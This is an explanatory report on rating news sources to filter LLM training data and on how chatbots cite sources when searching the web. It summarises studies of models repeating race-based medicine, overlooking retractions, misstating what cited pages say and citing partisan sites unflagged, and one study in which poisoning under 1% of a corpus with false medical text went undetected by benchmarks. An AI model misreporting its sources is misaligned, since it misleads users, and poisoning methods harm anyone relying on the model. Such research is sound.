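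How much the order of the scores matters depends on how a developer uses them. A filter that removed every site below 60 would remove both China Daily and Newsmax. If the developer repeated pages in proportion to their site's score, China Daily's pages would appear more than twice as often as Newsmax's. There is little sign that AI companies do either. Skibinski said the companies license only NewsGuard's data on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, not its ratings of American news sites. Anthropic and Microsoft told the Free Beacon that they don't train models on NewsGuard data, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not respond.

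### Certified procedures

The Journalism Trust Initiative certifies outlets based on how they work, not on whether their articles are true. The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders started it, and about 130 experts wrote the rules. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published them as *Journalism Trust Initiative* (2019), noting that they are not an official CEN standard.

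To comply, an outlet must disclose its owners and board members, including any active party membership, and rank its sources of income by size. It needs written editorial guidelines, a process for checking accuracy and a contact for complaints. It must correct errors as prominently as it made them, separate news from opinion, and label software-generated text. Small newsrooms and individual bloggers can also apply, and are exempt from some of the rules.

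Under the Journalism Trust Initiative's standard, an outlet first assesses itself by filling in a questionnaire. It can then publish its answers as a transparency report and have an independent organisation audit them. The Initiative counts more than 2,600 outlets in 135 countries that use the standard, and over 900 of them have published a report. The remaining two thirds may have done little more than start the questionnaire, so a developer relying on the scheme would have to look for outlets that had passed the audit.

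Certification is also voluntary, so a site missing from the register may be a hoax site or an excellent local paper that never applied. This makes the scheme more useful for promoting sites than for removing them. A newsroom can follow every procedure and still publish a false story. A state-owned outlet can meet the ownership rules by naming the government as its owner, although the standard also commits outlets to independence from political power. RT and the Russian embassy in France took part in drafting the standard, alongside the BBC, the Associated Press, NewsGuard and the Wikimedia movement.

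### Wikipedia's list of disputed sources

English Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of several hundred sources whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. They rate each one as generally reliable, generally unreliable or somewhere in between, and they "deprecate" the worst, which means editors should almost never cite them. One outlet can have several entries. Fox News, for example, has a separate entry for its coverage of politics and science.

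Any Wikipedia editor can open a discussion about a source. The strength of the arguments is supposed to count for more than the number of votes, and in important cases an editor who took no part sums up the result. A later discussion can overturn it. In 2017 the editors decided that the Daily Mail was generally unreliable and that articles should normally not cite it. NewsGuard also gave the Mail's website a bad rating at first, but later judged it generally reliable.

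The list records disputes, so it may not include a respected medical journal that nobody has questioned. Its decisions apply only to the English edition. Editors of other language editions make their own rules, and many smaller editions have no comparable list, so articles in another language may still cite a newspaper that English editors reject.

These decisions can affect a corpus even if its developer never looks at the list. Some quality filters use the pages that Wikipedia cites as examples of good text, so when editors stop citing a newspaper, its pages gradually disappear from those examples.

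### One new label and 9.2 million pages

State Media Monitor, the database that Li and colleagues used to find state media in web crawls, grades independence. Dragomir (2022), in *Typology*, bases the grades on three questions: who funds an outlet, who owns and governs it, and who controls its editorial line. The answers place it on one of seven levels:

1. State-controlled
2. Captured public
3. Captured private
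4. Independent, state-funded and state-managed
5. Independent, state-funded
6. Independent, state-managed
7. Independent public

An outlet counts as captured only if people linked to the state control its coverage persistently and systematically. Occasional political pressure, which exists almost everywhere, is not enough.

Marius Dragomir created the underlying database in 2004, and teams of experts have updated it since, according to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *State Media Monitor Methodology*. The 2024 edition covered 601 media organisations in 170 countries. Together they owned nearly 7,000 channels, newspapers, news agencies and portals, according to the Center's *Government-controlled media dominates around the world, says new report* (2024). That count excludes the websites of broadcasters and newspapers. To apply the grades to web pages, Li and colleagues had a language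 model suggest the web addresses and then checked them by hand, which gave them 1,183.

A low grade for independence doesn't mean an outlet is inaccurate. Al Jazeera has the same grade as China's Xinhua news agency, yet its articles in C4 did not show the corpus's bias against Arabs. A developer who removed every state-controlled outlet would lose those articles too.

The grades can also change while the text stays the same. This happened in 2025 to the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America. Its outlets account for about 9.2 million (58.3%) of the 15.7 million English pages that Li and colleagues collected from American state media. Under the 2024 grades, all 15.7 million would have counted as independent.

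| English pages from US state media | 2024 grades | 2025 grades |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 15.7 million | 6.5 million |
| Controlled | 0 | 9.2 million |

Suppose two developers start from the same crawls and remove all controlled state media, one using the 2024 grades and the other the 2025 grades. The second corpus will lack 9.2 million pages that are in the first. The United States has no controlled pages under the 2024 grades, but under the 2025 grades it has more than Russia, which has 8.3 million. Across the 16 countries with the most English pages, this one grading decision raises the number of controlled pages by 31%, from 29.7 million to 38.9 million, if all other grades stay the same.

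Many of the pages date from years when State Media Monitor still graded the agency as independent. A developer could avoid much of the problem by giving each page the grade its outlet had when the crawler saved it. The developer would have to keep the old grades, and would still misgrade pages saved after a change of control but before the raters noticed it.

### How far raters agree

Because ratings involve so many judgement calls, different organisations might rate the same site differently. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings that together cover 11,520 websites. NewsGuard had rated 8,178 of the sites, Media Bias/Fact Check 3,216, and a group of professional fact-checkers only 60.

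For each pair of sets, the researchers calculated the correlation between the ratings of the sites that both covered, and found values from 0.32 to 0.86. They also estimated the missing ratings and found that a single underlying scale accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings. Experts therefore mostly agree on which of two sites is better, and they place Reuters near the top and the conspiracy site Infowars near the bottom.

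The raters agree less on where unreliability begins. If one rater gives four sites 90, 70, 50 and 30 points, and a stricter one gives them 65, 55, 45 and 35, their scores correlate perfectly, but a cutoff of 60 removes two sites under the first rater and three under the second. In the real data, on a scale from 0 to 1, the fact-checkers put 80% of their sites below 0.60, while Ad Fontes Media, another rating company, put only 29% of its sites there. This is partly because the fact-checkers had mostly rated poor sites. But scores for the same site can also differ widely. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, received 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check, 0.60 from Ad Fontes and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

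With a cutoff, a small change in a site's score can also determine whether a filter includes the whole site. In September 2022 Fox News had a NewsGuard score of 57, and by late 2024 NewsGuard listed it as credible. A filter with a cutoff of 60 would have excluded the whole site in September 2022 and included it in late 2024.

For research on averages, the choice of rater seems to matter less. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) measured the reliability and political leaning of the sources that GPT models cited when they searched the web. Replacing NewsGuard's scores with the combined scores from Lin and colleagues left the patterns largely the same. The published combined scores contain no NewsGuard data, so the comparison is a meaningful check.

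Agreement among the raters would be stronger evidence if they had developed their standards independently. Lin and colleagues point out that a bias common to all the raters would also appear in the combined score. The raters share professional ideas and sometimes personnel. For example, NewsGuard and Dragomir both contributed to the Journalism Trust Initiative's rules.

Readers agree with the experts much less consistently. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings with surveys of the public for 27 American and 20 German outlets. In the United States, the experts' ratings correlated at 0.77 with the views of independents, 0.72 with those of Democrats and −0.47 with those of Republicans, though the Republican figure was not statistically significant with so few outlets. In Germany, the correlation was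 0.86 among people who agree with the mainstream media and −0.08 among those who reject them. These figures suggest which readers would object to a chatbot that followed the experts. They don't show that the experts are wrong, because trust is not a measure of accuracy.

Little is known about whether raters agree outside the West. Lin and colleagues calculated their correlations for whole lists, without separating countries or languages. NewsGuard covers nine Western countries, the Journalism Trust Initiative gives no bad marks, and State Media Monitor doesn't judge accuracy. As a result, few outlets in Turkmen or Uyghur have even two ratings to compare. State media supply much of the available text in these languages.

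### Ratings by language models

A language model could fill such gaps, since it can rate a site in seconds. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, on 2,286 English-language news sites. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of these sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable. Each model received the text of a site's homepage and had to call the site reliable or unreliable, without a definition of either word.

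The models correctly classified between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse with the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rated 32% of them unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The task may partly explain this, because a homepage seldom shows whether a newspaper corrects its errors.

Nearly half of the sites in the test were unreliable. When unreliable sites are rarer, wrongly flagged sites make up a larger share of what a filter removes. For example, suppose a model catches 97% of unreliable sites but wrongly flags 32% of reliable ones. In a collection of 900 reliable sites and 100 unreliable ones, it would flag 288 reliable sites and 97 unreliable ones, so about three quarters of the sites removed would be reliable.

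Among sites that NewsGuard rates reliable, the models also misjudged right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. When the models listed the homepage words behind their verdicts, terms such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state" recurred for unreliable sites. Loru and colleagues think the models learned this link from training text in which extremist language and misinformation often occur together, and then applied it to ordinary conservative journalism. A developer who used these ratings to filter the next training corpus would pass that bias on to the next model.

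The models may not need the page's text to rate a site. Loru and colleagues repeated the test with only the site's web address and measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of sites deserving a flag that get one. A perfect score is 1. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's only from 0.79 to 0.77. Much of the rating must therefore come from what the models had already learned about the outlets. This works for well-known outlets, but a new or obscure site has no reputation in the training data.

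Wenzel Neves and colleagues found that three open models agreed closely with Media Bias/Fact Check on credibility, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for German ones. But two of the models sometimes named Media Bias/Fact Check or another rating organisation when they explained their answers, which suggests that they had seen such ratings in training. If so, their agreement comes partly from memorised ratings and can't count as independent confirmation.

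The German result is limited evidence that the method works equally well in other languages, because most of those 20 outlets are probably well known. Loru and colleagues also tested 27 Italian sites, using software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash that fetched each site's homepage and up to two articles before rating it. The agents identified every unreliable site but were less accurate overall than in the English test, again because they rated reliable sites as unreliable. The 50 volunteers who followed the same steps did worse, and their ratings were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's.

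Some models decline to rate a source when they lack information about it. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested eight models and found that the larger ones declined more often. This is sensible, but it leaves gaps in the ratings for little-known sites, where a developer most needs help.

Detailed instructions from experts may improve the results. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), specialists wrote down their standards for judging chatbots' news answers, including the quality of the sources used. AI judges given these standards did substantially better than leading models without them on every measure of source quality, with F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.97 on two of the measures. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.83 and 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. According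 to *NewsBench* (2026), which covers the same kind of test, another expert decides the correct answer when two disagree. These AI judges reproduce their experts' standards, so the choice of experts matters as much as it does at NewsGuard.

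## Errors and prejudice in reputable sources

Filtering whole sites by reliability keeps any false articles on the reliable sites and removes any accurate ones on the rest.

### A million articles

Suppose a corpus contains a million news articles. Well-rated sites published 800,000 of them, and 2% of those contain a false claim. Poorly rated sites published the other 200,000, and 20% of those contain one.

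| Published by | Sound articles | Articles with a false claim | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-rated sites | 784,000 | 16,000 | 2% |
| Poorly rated sites | 160,000 | 40,000 | 20% |
| All sites | 944,000 | 56,000 | 5.6% |

Dropping the poorly rated sites cuts the false share from 5.6% to 2% and removes 71% of the false articles. It also discards 160,000 sound articles, four for every false one it removes, and keeps 16,000 false ones. A stricter cutoff would remove some of those 16,000, but dropping a site with a 2% error rate discards 49 sound articles for each false one.

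The table counts only false claims. It treats accurate reports that feed a prejudice, like the one about the burglary, as sound.

### Race in the kidney formula

Some errors in reputable sources were once official advice. Doctors estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood from age, sex and the level of creatinine, a waste product. The standard American formula of 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A patient whose other values gave 55 millilitres a minute would be recorded as 64 if Black, which made their kidneys appear healthier.

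According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended removing race from the formula for estimating kidney function in 2021, and the rules for kidney transplants dropped it in July 2022. Until then, Black patients qualified for a transplant referral at a later stage of the disease than others. Filtering sources by reliability would not have kept the old formula out of training data, because medical journals and hospitals had good reason to publish it at the time.

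In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues put nine questions, five times each, to Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude, GPT-4 and ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. Two physicians checked every answer for debunked claims about race, and all four chatbots produced some. Answers about kidney function mentioned race even when the question did not, while answers about lung capacity mentioned it only when the question named a Black patient. GPT-4, for example, put normal lung function 10–15% lower for Black people. All four also described racial differences in skin thickness that don't exist.

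Yet all four correctly denied that white people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human ratings during post-training may have corrected answers on notorious subjects. A rater can recognise the claim about brains as racist without medical training, but few raters would notice an outdated multiplier in a kidney formula.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured how large that multiplier was in three models from 2023 and 2024. They invented 20,000 patients, asked each model to estimate their kidney function, and fitted the answers to the official formula. Taking logarithms turns the formula's multiplications into additions, so that ordinary regression can estimate each part:

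log(kidney function) = terms for creatinine, age and sex + log(ε) × Black

"Black" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for white ones, and ε is the race multiplier. For GPT-4, ε was 1.153, close to the old formula's abandoned 1.159. It was higher for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.227, while Gemini 1.5 Pro made almost no adjustment, at 1.008.

Experts still argue about the change. Williams (2025) defended the race-corrected formula in a letter to a kidney journal, *Comment on "Kidney Function and Incident Stroke and Dementia"*. He used the records of African Americans whom the new formula had moved into a worse category. Their dementia rate was 11.4 cases per 1,000 person-years, which was closer to the rate for patients whom both formulas placed in the better category (5.6) than for those whom both placed in the worse one (23.3). A developer who accepts only medical journals will therefore collect both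 positions, and the journals' reliability ratings don't help a model choose between them.

### Newer tests of medical models

Tests of treatment decisions now find much less racial bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, descriptions of patients in pain. The descriptions varied only in race and sex, which were either stated or implied by a name. Some models ran in several settings, for a total of 24 configurations and 1,386 comparisons. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant differences between groups. Pain ratings for the groups were within one point of each other on a scale from 0 to 10.

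The results for opioids are less certain. In a first round with four models, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered more than the patient's identity, since the same white man received the high dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model.

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) found no significant racial differences in GPT-5's accuracy when it diagnosed from text, three in Claude Sonnet 4.5's and one in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. That is four significant differences in 108 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about five at the usual 5% threshold.

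Models do worse when they invent patients. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 cases of 18 diseases, set in the United States. Across the diseases, the share of Black patients in the invented cases exceeded the real share by a median of 44 percentage points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1. An earlier test had found an excess of 15 points for GPT-4.

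This exaggeration can come from true statements, so removing false or unreliable pages would not be enough to prevent it. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common among Black Americans, and medical sources often mention this. In a sample of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 chose a patient's race using phrases such as "more prevalent in", without giving any figures. Always picking the most likely group exaggerates a real difference, just as always picking the most likely pronoun would refer to every nurse as "she".

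### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when it finds serious errors or fraud, but the journal keeps its reputation, and copies of the paper remain online. A copy that a crawler saved before the retraction carries no warning.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited retracted papers of all. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools made for researchers did not answer all five correctly for any paper. One of them, SciSpace, included the retracted paper in its overview without a warning in eight of 15 cases. The scoring was strict, and an answer that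 called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong.

Models can overlook a retraction even when asked to judge a paper's quality. Researchers had GPT-4o mini assess 217 retracted or officially questioned papers 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the problems, according to Library Learning Space's *Study finds the chatbot doesn't acknowledge concerns with problematic studies* (2025). In a test described by the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. It referred to retracted papers in five answers and advised caution in three.

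Retracted papers are comparatively easy to filter, because Retraction Watch, a site that monitors scientific publishing, keeps a database of retractions. A developer could compare a corpus with that list and remove the papers without having to judge their claims. News reports and later articles that repeat a retracted finding would stay in the corpus.

### A technique that doesn't exist

"Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory method but means nothing. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced it to two 1950s papers in Bacteriological Reviews. The journal printed its text in two columns, and the software used to digitise the pages read straight across, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next.

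Decades later, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared in Iranian papers, probably through an unrelated translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

Snoswell and colleagues had language models complete extracts from the original papers. GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and it persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Based on public information about the models' training data, the researchers think the phrase most likely entered through Common Crawl, but they can't confirm it.

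The publishers were slow to act. Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, first told Retraction Watch (2025) that an editor accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". It later issued a correction. A blocklist could now catch the phrase, but it would also remove the articles that explain the mistake and would miss similar errors that nobody has discovered.

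### National IQ figures

In 2024 Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the British anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, searched Google for the average IQ of various countries. Google's AI-written summaries gave exact numbers, such as 75.2 for Kenya, according to a passage from WIRED's investigation reprinted by Mind Matters. Hermansson recognised the figures because he was trying to debunk the dataset they came from. Its creator, Richard Lynn, had been a professor at the University of Ulster and, for two decades, president of the Pioneer Fund, which backed research on racial differences.

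People of Color in Tech (2024) notes that Lynn's samples were dubious and his methods questionable. White supremacists use his numbers to rank races. Microsoft's Copilot and the search service Perplexity drew on the same work. An academic title and figures given to a decimal place make such data look like real measurements.

Google removed the summaries and told WIRED that some searches have little high-quality material to draw on (*Google, Microsoft, and Perplexity Are Promoting Scientific Racism in Search Results*, 2024). The ordinary results still displayed Lynn's figures in a highlighted extract. Source ratings would help here only if they led a chatbot to say it had found no trustworthy figure. Otherwise, removing the worst site would promote the next one that copied the same table.

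### Mistakes in official language

False claims may do more harm in a respectable format. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether 20 language models would accept false medical advice. They used health myths from Reddit and real hospital discharge notes to which they had added one invented recommendation. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted the false claims almost 47% of the time in hospital notes and 9% of the time in Reddit posts. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that several models accepted the advice in one note to drink cold milk for bleeding in the gullet.

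The two groups of claims differed in content as well as format. Popular myths have many refutations online, while an invented line in a discharge note has none, so the gap overstates the effect of format alone. But the models were also more likely to agree when the person asking claimed to be a senior clinician, which supports the view that signs of authority influence them.

A small amount of false text can affect a model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced far less than 1% of The Pile with false medical text. Models trained on the altered corpus repeated more medical errors than models trained on the original, but scored just as well on the usual medical tests.

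Their false text was deliberate and concentrated on medicine, whereas honest mistakes by good newspapers are scattered over many subjects and often contradict each other, so the 2% of false articles left in the example above would do less damage per page. But some errors in reputable sources are all biased in the same direction, as the race multiplier was, and a low average error rate can hide them.

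### Checking claims instead of sources

Supporters of source ratings can reply that most false claims come from a few bad sites, and that nobody can check every claim separately. The first argument depends on how much the bad sites publish. With the error rates in the example, poorly rated sites produce most of the false articles only if

0.20 × s > 0.02 × (1 − s)

where s is their share of all articles. That requires s to be above 9.1%, or about one article in eleven. In the example they publish 20%, and the argument holds. If they published 5%, well-rated sites would be responsible for 19,000 of 29,000 false articles, and dropping the bad sites would remove only about a third. The share also varies by subject, so ratings could work well for articles about vaccines and do little for those about local politics.

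The second argument is right that checking articles by hand is impractical. At ten minutes each, a million articles would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 90 years of full-time work. A physician writing for KevinMD (2026) likewise considers the medical literature extremely difficult to verify, with some 40 million citations in the PubMed database alone.

Software can check far more text when it looks for something specific. Retraction Watch reports that the Problematic Paper Screener, which now flags "vegetative electron microscopy", searches 130 million scientific articles every week for known nonsense phrases and other signs of fraud. It finds only the kinds of errors that people have already described.

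Alber and colleagues propose a more general check for medical answers. Software compares the relationships asserted in a chatbot's answer with those in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The check runs almost instantly on ordinary computers, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the researchers work. It caught 91.9% of harmful answers. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of that rate and the share of flags that were correct, was 0.857, which implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm.

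Chatbots that rely on memory are poor at identifying retracted papers. When researchers tested 21 of them, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers on average, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They also wrongly flagged about 4.5% of valid papers, and almost 18% of the valid papers by Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist with a long record of retractions. The chatbots apparently judged Boldt's papers partly by his reputation, the same shortcut that source ratings use.

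The next table applies these error rates to the million articles. If half of the answers in the knowledge-graph test were harmful, the false alarms in that test amount to 23% of the harmless answers. The weaker checker performs about as well as the chatbots did on retracted papers.

| Method | Sound articles lost | False articles left | False share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop all poorly rated sites | 160,000 | 16,000 | 2.0% |
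| Check every article (catches 92%, wrongly flags 23%) | 217,000 | 4,500 | 0.6% |
| Check every article (catches 50%, wrongly flags 4.5%) | 42,000 | 28,000 | 3.0% |
| Check only poorly rated sites (catches 92%, wrongly flags 23%) | 37,000 | 19,200 | 2.1% |

Compared with the source filter, the sensitive checker leaves far fewer false articles but discards more sound ones, while the weaker checker does the reverse. A checker must wrongly flag less than 17% of sound articles to discard fewer of them than the source filter does.

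The last row combines the two approaches by using ratings to decide where to check. This leaves almost the same false share as dropping the poorly rated sites, but keeps about 123,000 of their sound articles and requires a fifth of the checks. The figures are illustrative, since both error rates come from medical tasks and news is harder to check. A knowledge graph can store which drug treats which disease, but no comparable database covers a speech given yesterday or a disputed border.

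A claim checker also needs a reference, which can be wrong. A checker using a knowledge graph that contained the kidney formula that was standard in 2015 would have marked the race multiplier as correct and flagged a doctor's rejection of it.

Checking claims is even less effective against prejudice than against error, because accurate statements like the one about sarcoidosis would pass. To find that kind of slant, a developer has to compare how often thousands of articles mention a group with how often the facts justify mentioning it.

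## How chatbots choose sources when they search the web

Corpus filters and most claim checks act on text before training. When a chatbot searches the web, it reads pages that never went through those filters, some of them only hours old. Live search can therefore expose it to unreliable text even if the developer cleaned the training corpus perfectly.

### From the question to the cited page

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chatbot usually searches the web. Suppose a user asks whether crime in a town has risen since an asylum centre opened there. The model turns the question into one or more search queries. A search engine finds and ranks pages that match each query, and software passes the highest-ranked pages to the model. The model then writes an answer from these pages and links to some of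 them.

Unreliable text can gain an advantage at each step. A query for the town's "crime statistics" will probably find police tables, while a query for "asylum centre crime" will find news reports and angry blog posts. The search engine can return only pages that publishers let it copy, and it ranks them by factors such as relevance and popularity, which don't show whether a page is true. The model then chooses among the results using associations it learned in training. Loru and colleagues found that models misjudge reliable right-leaning news sites especially often, so a model might also pass over such sites in the results. If the results contain only one side's pages, the answer tends to reflect that side's view, as the experiment with state media and disputed borders showed.

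### What a search repairs

A model's weights contain no news from after the last crawl and no record of where a claim came from. A web search can supply both recent news and a link to the source, but in practice it often fails at each.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest test by journalists. In June and July 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. All of them asked the same 30 news questions, and some added their own. According to the study's companion guide, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue that could materially mislead the user. That figure includes false facts, altered quotations, missing context and opinion presented as fact as well as bad sourcing,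 so it doesn't measure sourcing errors alone.

Some answers were out of date even though the chatbots had searched the web. In May 2025, ChatGPT said the Pope was Francis, who had died, although the page it cited had the correct answer, Leo XIV. Copilot did not count Sweden as a NATO member because it had found, and accurately reported, an article from 2023, before Sweden joined.

The toolkit lists 14 kinds of sourcing failure. ChatGPT linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article about a nonexistent EU policy. Gemini wrote that American tariffs applied to "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited gave fentanyl trafficking as the reason for the tariffs. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian news site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but answered that, according to the site, he had not. Source ratings would not prevent errors like Gemini's, because the model misused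 the page it cited. The broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so they have an interest in the result, but anyone can check these examples against the cited pages.

The summaries that Google puts above its search results also contain unsupported claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites research from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine of the summaries' factual claims. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were made up.

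A link can also lead to the wrong publisher. In early 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested eight AI search tools by giving them excerpts from 200 news articles and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. Every excerpt was one for which a Google search returned the original article in the top three results. The tools still invented some links and cited copies of articles on other sites, even for publishers that had licensed their content to AI companies. A reader who looks up the cited site's rating may therefore be judging an outlet that only reprinted the story. The same problem can arise when developers remove duplicates from a corpus.

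### Which sites chatbots cite

Most news that chatbots cite comes from outlets with good ratings. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from conversations in which users compared the answers of 12 search models between March and May 2025. Only 9% of the citations led to news outlets. The table describes these news citations, and its first three rows leave out unrated outlets.

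| Share of news citations that went to | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| The company's 20 most cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |

Yang rated the quality of outlets using the combined expert ratings from Lin and colleagues. The political leaning scores are based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared an outlet's links on Twitter, so they describe the outlet's audience, not its articles. OpenAI's models relied heavily on news agencies, and Reuters alone received 22.8% of their news citations. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* likewise found that the Associated Press, CNN and US government sites were among the sources GPT models cited most when checking political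 claims.

In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found no significant link between the quality or leaning of the outlets and which answer users preferred. Users tended to prefer the longer answer. Training a chatbot on such preferences therefore does little to make it find better sources.

These reassuring percentages cover only outlets that someone has already listed and rated. A new site that imitates a local newspaper probably isn't on any list of news outlets, so Yang would count it among the 91% of citations that are not news.

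Zhang and colleagues compared six AI search services with the first page of results from Google and Bing, using 55,936 queries from the summer of 2025. The AI services cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while the search engines listed 10.3. Of all the domains, 37% appeared only in the AI answers. The study's design partly explains that share, since six services will turn up more sites than two, and a site missing from Google's first page may be on its second. But even a single AI service and a single search engine shared fewer than 40% of their domains on average for the same query.

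The AI services' sources were no more credible overall than the search engines'. This result depends heavily on Wikipedia, which made up almost a third of the rated citations and scores just below the middle of the credibility scale. Gemini had the lowest credibility scores, and 41% of its citations were to Wikipedia. Someone who trusts Wikipedia more than Media Bias/Fact Check does would rank the services differently.

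Compared with the search engines, the AI services favoured pages in simpler language, and all except ChatGPT favoured less visited sites. That may help small expert sites, but it may also help someone who sets up a new site so that it will be cited.

Chatbots cite state media more often in answers about foreign affairs. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study that put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. In 35% of the answers about foreign policy, the chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as China's Global Times or Russia's RT. Some of these citations may be appropriate, for example when an answer reports the Chinese government's position. Many reputable news sites disallow ChatGPT's page-fetching crawler, which may also contribute to its use of state media.

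### Partisan sites in election answers

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard tested how chatbots handle "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that look like independent local news outlets. Its analysts picked six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and wrote questions based on the sites' recent coverage of candidates and issues. They published the results in Politico in September, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes them at length. Across seven chatbots, 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site.

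If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, it answered 24, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site, out of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

A single answer changes a chatbot's score by about four points, so the middle of this ranking means little. The lack of warnings is a clearer result, since only one of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site identified such a site as partisan. In 7.7% of all answers, the text cited only partisan sites, although other links followed at the end.

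NewsGuard asked about subjects that the partisan sites had covered, some of which other outlets may have ignored, so the 48.2% figure does not apply to election questions in general. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts think the main reason for this gap may be that the left-leaning sites publish far more often.

NewsGuard also sells a remedy for the problem it measured. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points to NewsGuard's paid source ratings and notes that Politico did not replicate the audit. NewsGuard has its own chatbot, which answers only from sources the company rates as generally reliable.

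Two news organisations found similar problems in their tests. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR on ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the candidate Sean McCann. When NPR asked which candidates in his district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann first and linked to the Beacon. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those in the test. NPR could not find out who runs the sites. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting them, so a chatbot can search the web without promoting such sites.

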